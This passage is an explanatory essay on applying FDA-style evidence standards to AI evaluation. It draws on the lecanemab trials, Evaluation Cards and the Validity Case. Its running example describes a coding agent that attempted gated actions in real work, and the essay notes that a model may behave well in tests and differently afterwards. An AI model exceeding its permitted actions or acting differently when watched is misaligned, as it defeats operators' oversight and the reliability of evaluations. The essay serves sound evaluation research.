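A composite score can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose one agent completes 95% of its tasks and respects its limits in 80% of scenarios, while another completes 75% and respects them in 99%. With equal weights, the first scores 87.5 and the second 87. For this reason, Mukundan and colleagues warn against combining assessments into a single risk score.

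The remaining option is to use one primary measure and others to support it, as in CLARITY-AD. Readers then know in advance which result will determine the conclusion, but they may count the supporting measures as independent confirmation even when those measures share the primary measure's errors. If the gate's list omits a type of action and the scenario writers worked from the same list, both measures will miss that type and seem to confirm each other.

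People may also be tempted to discount a failed primary result when supporting results are favourable. An earlier lecanemab trial used the ADCOMS composite as its main measure. According to *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*, success required an 80% probability that the drug slowed decline by at least 25% after 12 months, but the probability was only 64%. Secondary analyses at 18 months were favourable, with estimated slowing of 27% and 30%. It would have been a mistake either to approve the drug on those results or to abandon it. CLARITY-AD tested the drug again with a new primary endpoint at 18 months and found 27% slowing.

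For the coding agent, the best rule is probably to choose one primary measure and let supporting measures overturn a good primary result but not a bad one. Bad scenario results would then block wider access however good the pilot looked, but good scenario results couldn't make up for five confirmed attempts in real work. This rule doesn't protect against an error that all the measures share. The engineers' later reports of lost work are the best check on that, because they don't depend on anyone having listed the action beforehand.

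### Similar proposals for AI

Several recent proposals cover parts of the same case. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines published scores with information about the benchmark and the settings used. The cards draw mostly on existing databases, so evaluators don't have to fill in another long form. Each card shows whether a result includes the settings needed to rerun it, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether reports from different sources are comparable.

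The researchers applied the cards to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They found that:

- 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test
- the typical benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation
- only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks
- scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric.

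Developers may have published some of the missing details in places the databases don't cover. Even so, most public scores come with too little information to support parts C, E or G.

Mukundan and colleagues propose a Validity Case for AI systems that make consequential claims about people. It resembles the FDA's rationale more closely, because an institution has to justify each claim behind a decision. In their example, an employer uses a model that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job, and treats a low score as a sign of poor diligence. However accurate the predictions are, they give the employer no evidence about diligence.

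| Proposal | Closest part of the FDA's approach | Who supplies the information | What follows from a weak case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | Documentation for parts C, E and G | Existing databases, with some voluntary additions | Readers see the gap, with no pass or fail |
| Context specification (Holmes and colleagues) | Context of use and part H | People who adopt, use or are affected by the system | The brief records the uncertainty for later evaluation |
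| Validity Case (Mukundan and colleagues) | All eight parts, most clearly B, F and H | Provider and deployer, with review by an assessor | The institution reformulates the claim, gathers evidence, or restricts or suspends use |

A good result for the coding agent would be what Mukundan and colleagues call evidence for a bounded use. They note that a successful trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow it tested, not the model alone. The pilot likewise supports the agent with the gate in place. The agent may have become more careful after the gate stopped it once, so the company would need new evidence before removing the gate.

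No one has yet shown that any of the three proposals improves decisions. Interview participants liked the Evaluation Cards, but systematic usability tests are still to come. The other two proposals are supported by worked examples. Mukundan and colleagues say that their approach needs empirical evaluation and that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.

### Objections to FDA analogies

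Most published criticism of comparisons with the FDA concerns approval regulation, in which a developer must test a product and a regulator can then block its release. A company can use the eight-part rationale without such a regulator, but several of the objections also apply to measurement.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA's system depends on conditions that advanced AI doesn't yet meet. A drug is a molecule that a regulator can identify, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can modify it and change its risks. Companies that deploy a model may lack the information to test it properly. Training may also produce a model that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards.

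They also doubt that regulators can list the possible harms in advance. People who design tests tend to look for problems they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. The coding agent's gate has the same problem, because its list of actions is incomplete and more care with the listed actions wouldn't fix that.

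Carpenter and Ezell don't consider these problems insurmountable. The FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and cancer research, and AI evaluation may improve in the same way. Training an advanced model takes so much computing power that regulators may be able to detect it, and if only a few companies can afford the training, overseeing them will be easier. *Certified Safe* (2024) acknowledges the difficulties but argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for advanced AI, and it recommends steps for them to take first. It also notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024. Those devices have narrower uses than a general-purpose model, so their context of use is much easier to state.

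Another objection is that documentation may not work unless a regulator can refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies test more than they otherwise would because the FDA can keep a product off the market. The companies also have reason to protect their reputation with the agency, since it will judge their next drug. An AI developer that publishes an incomplete case usually faces no such penalty, which may help explain why so much documentation is missing.

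Other organisations can supply some of that pressure. The software company in the example can refuse to widen the agent's access, and a large customer can refuse to buy without a complete case. But the company also wants the agent to save it time, so it may be tempted to accept a weak case. An assessor who gains nothing from the agent's approval would find it easier to reject a weak case.
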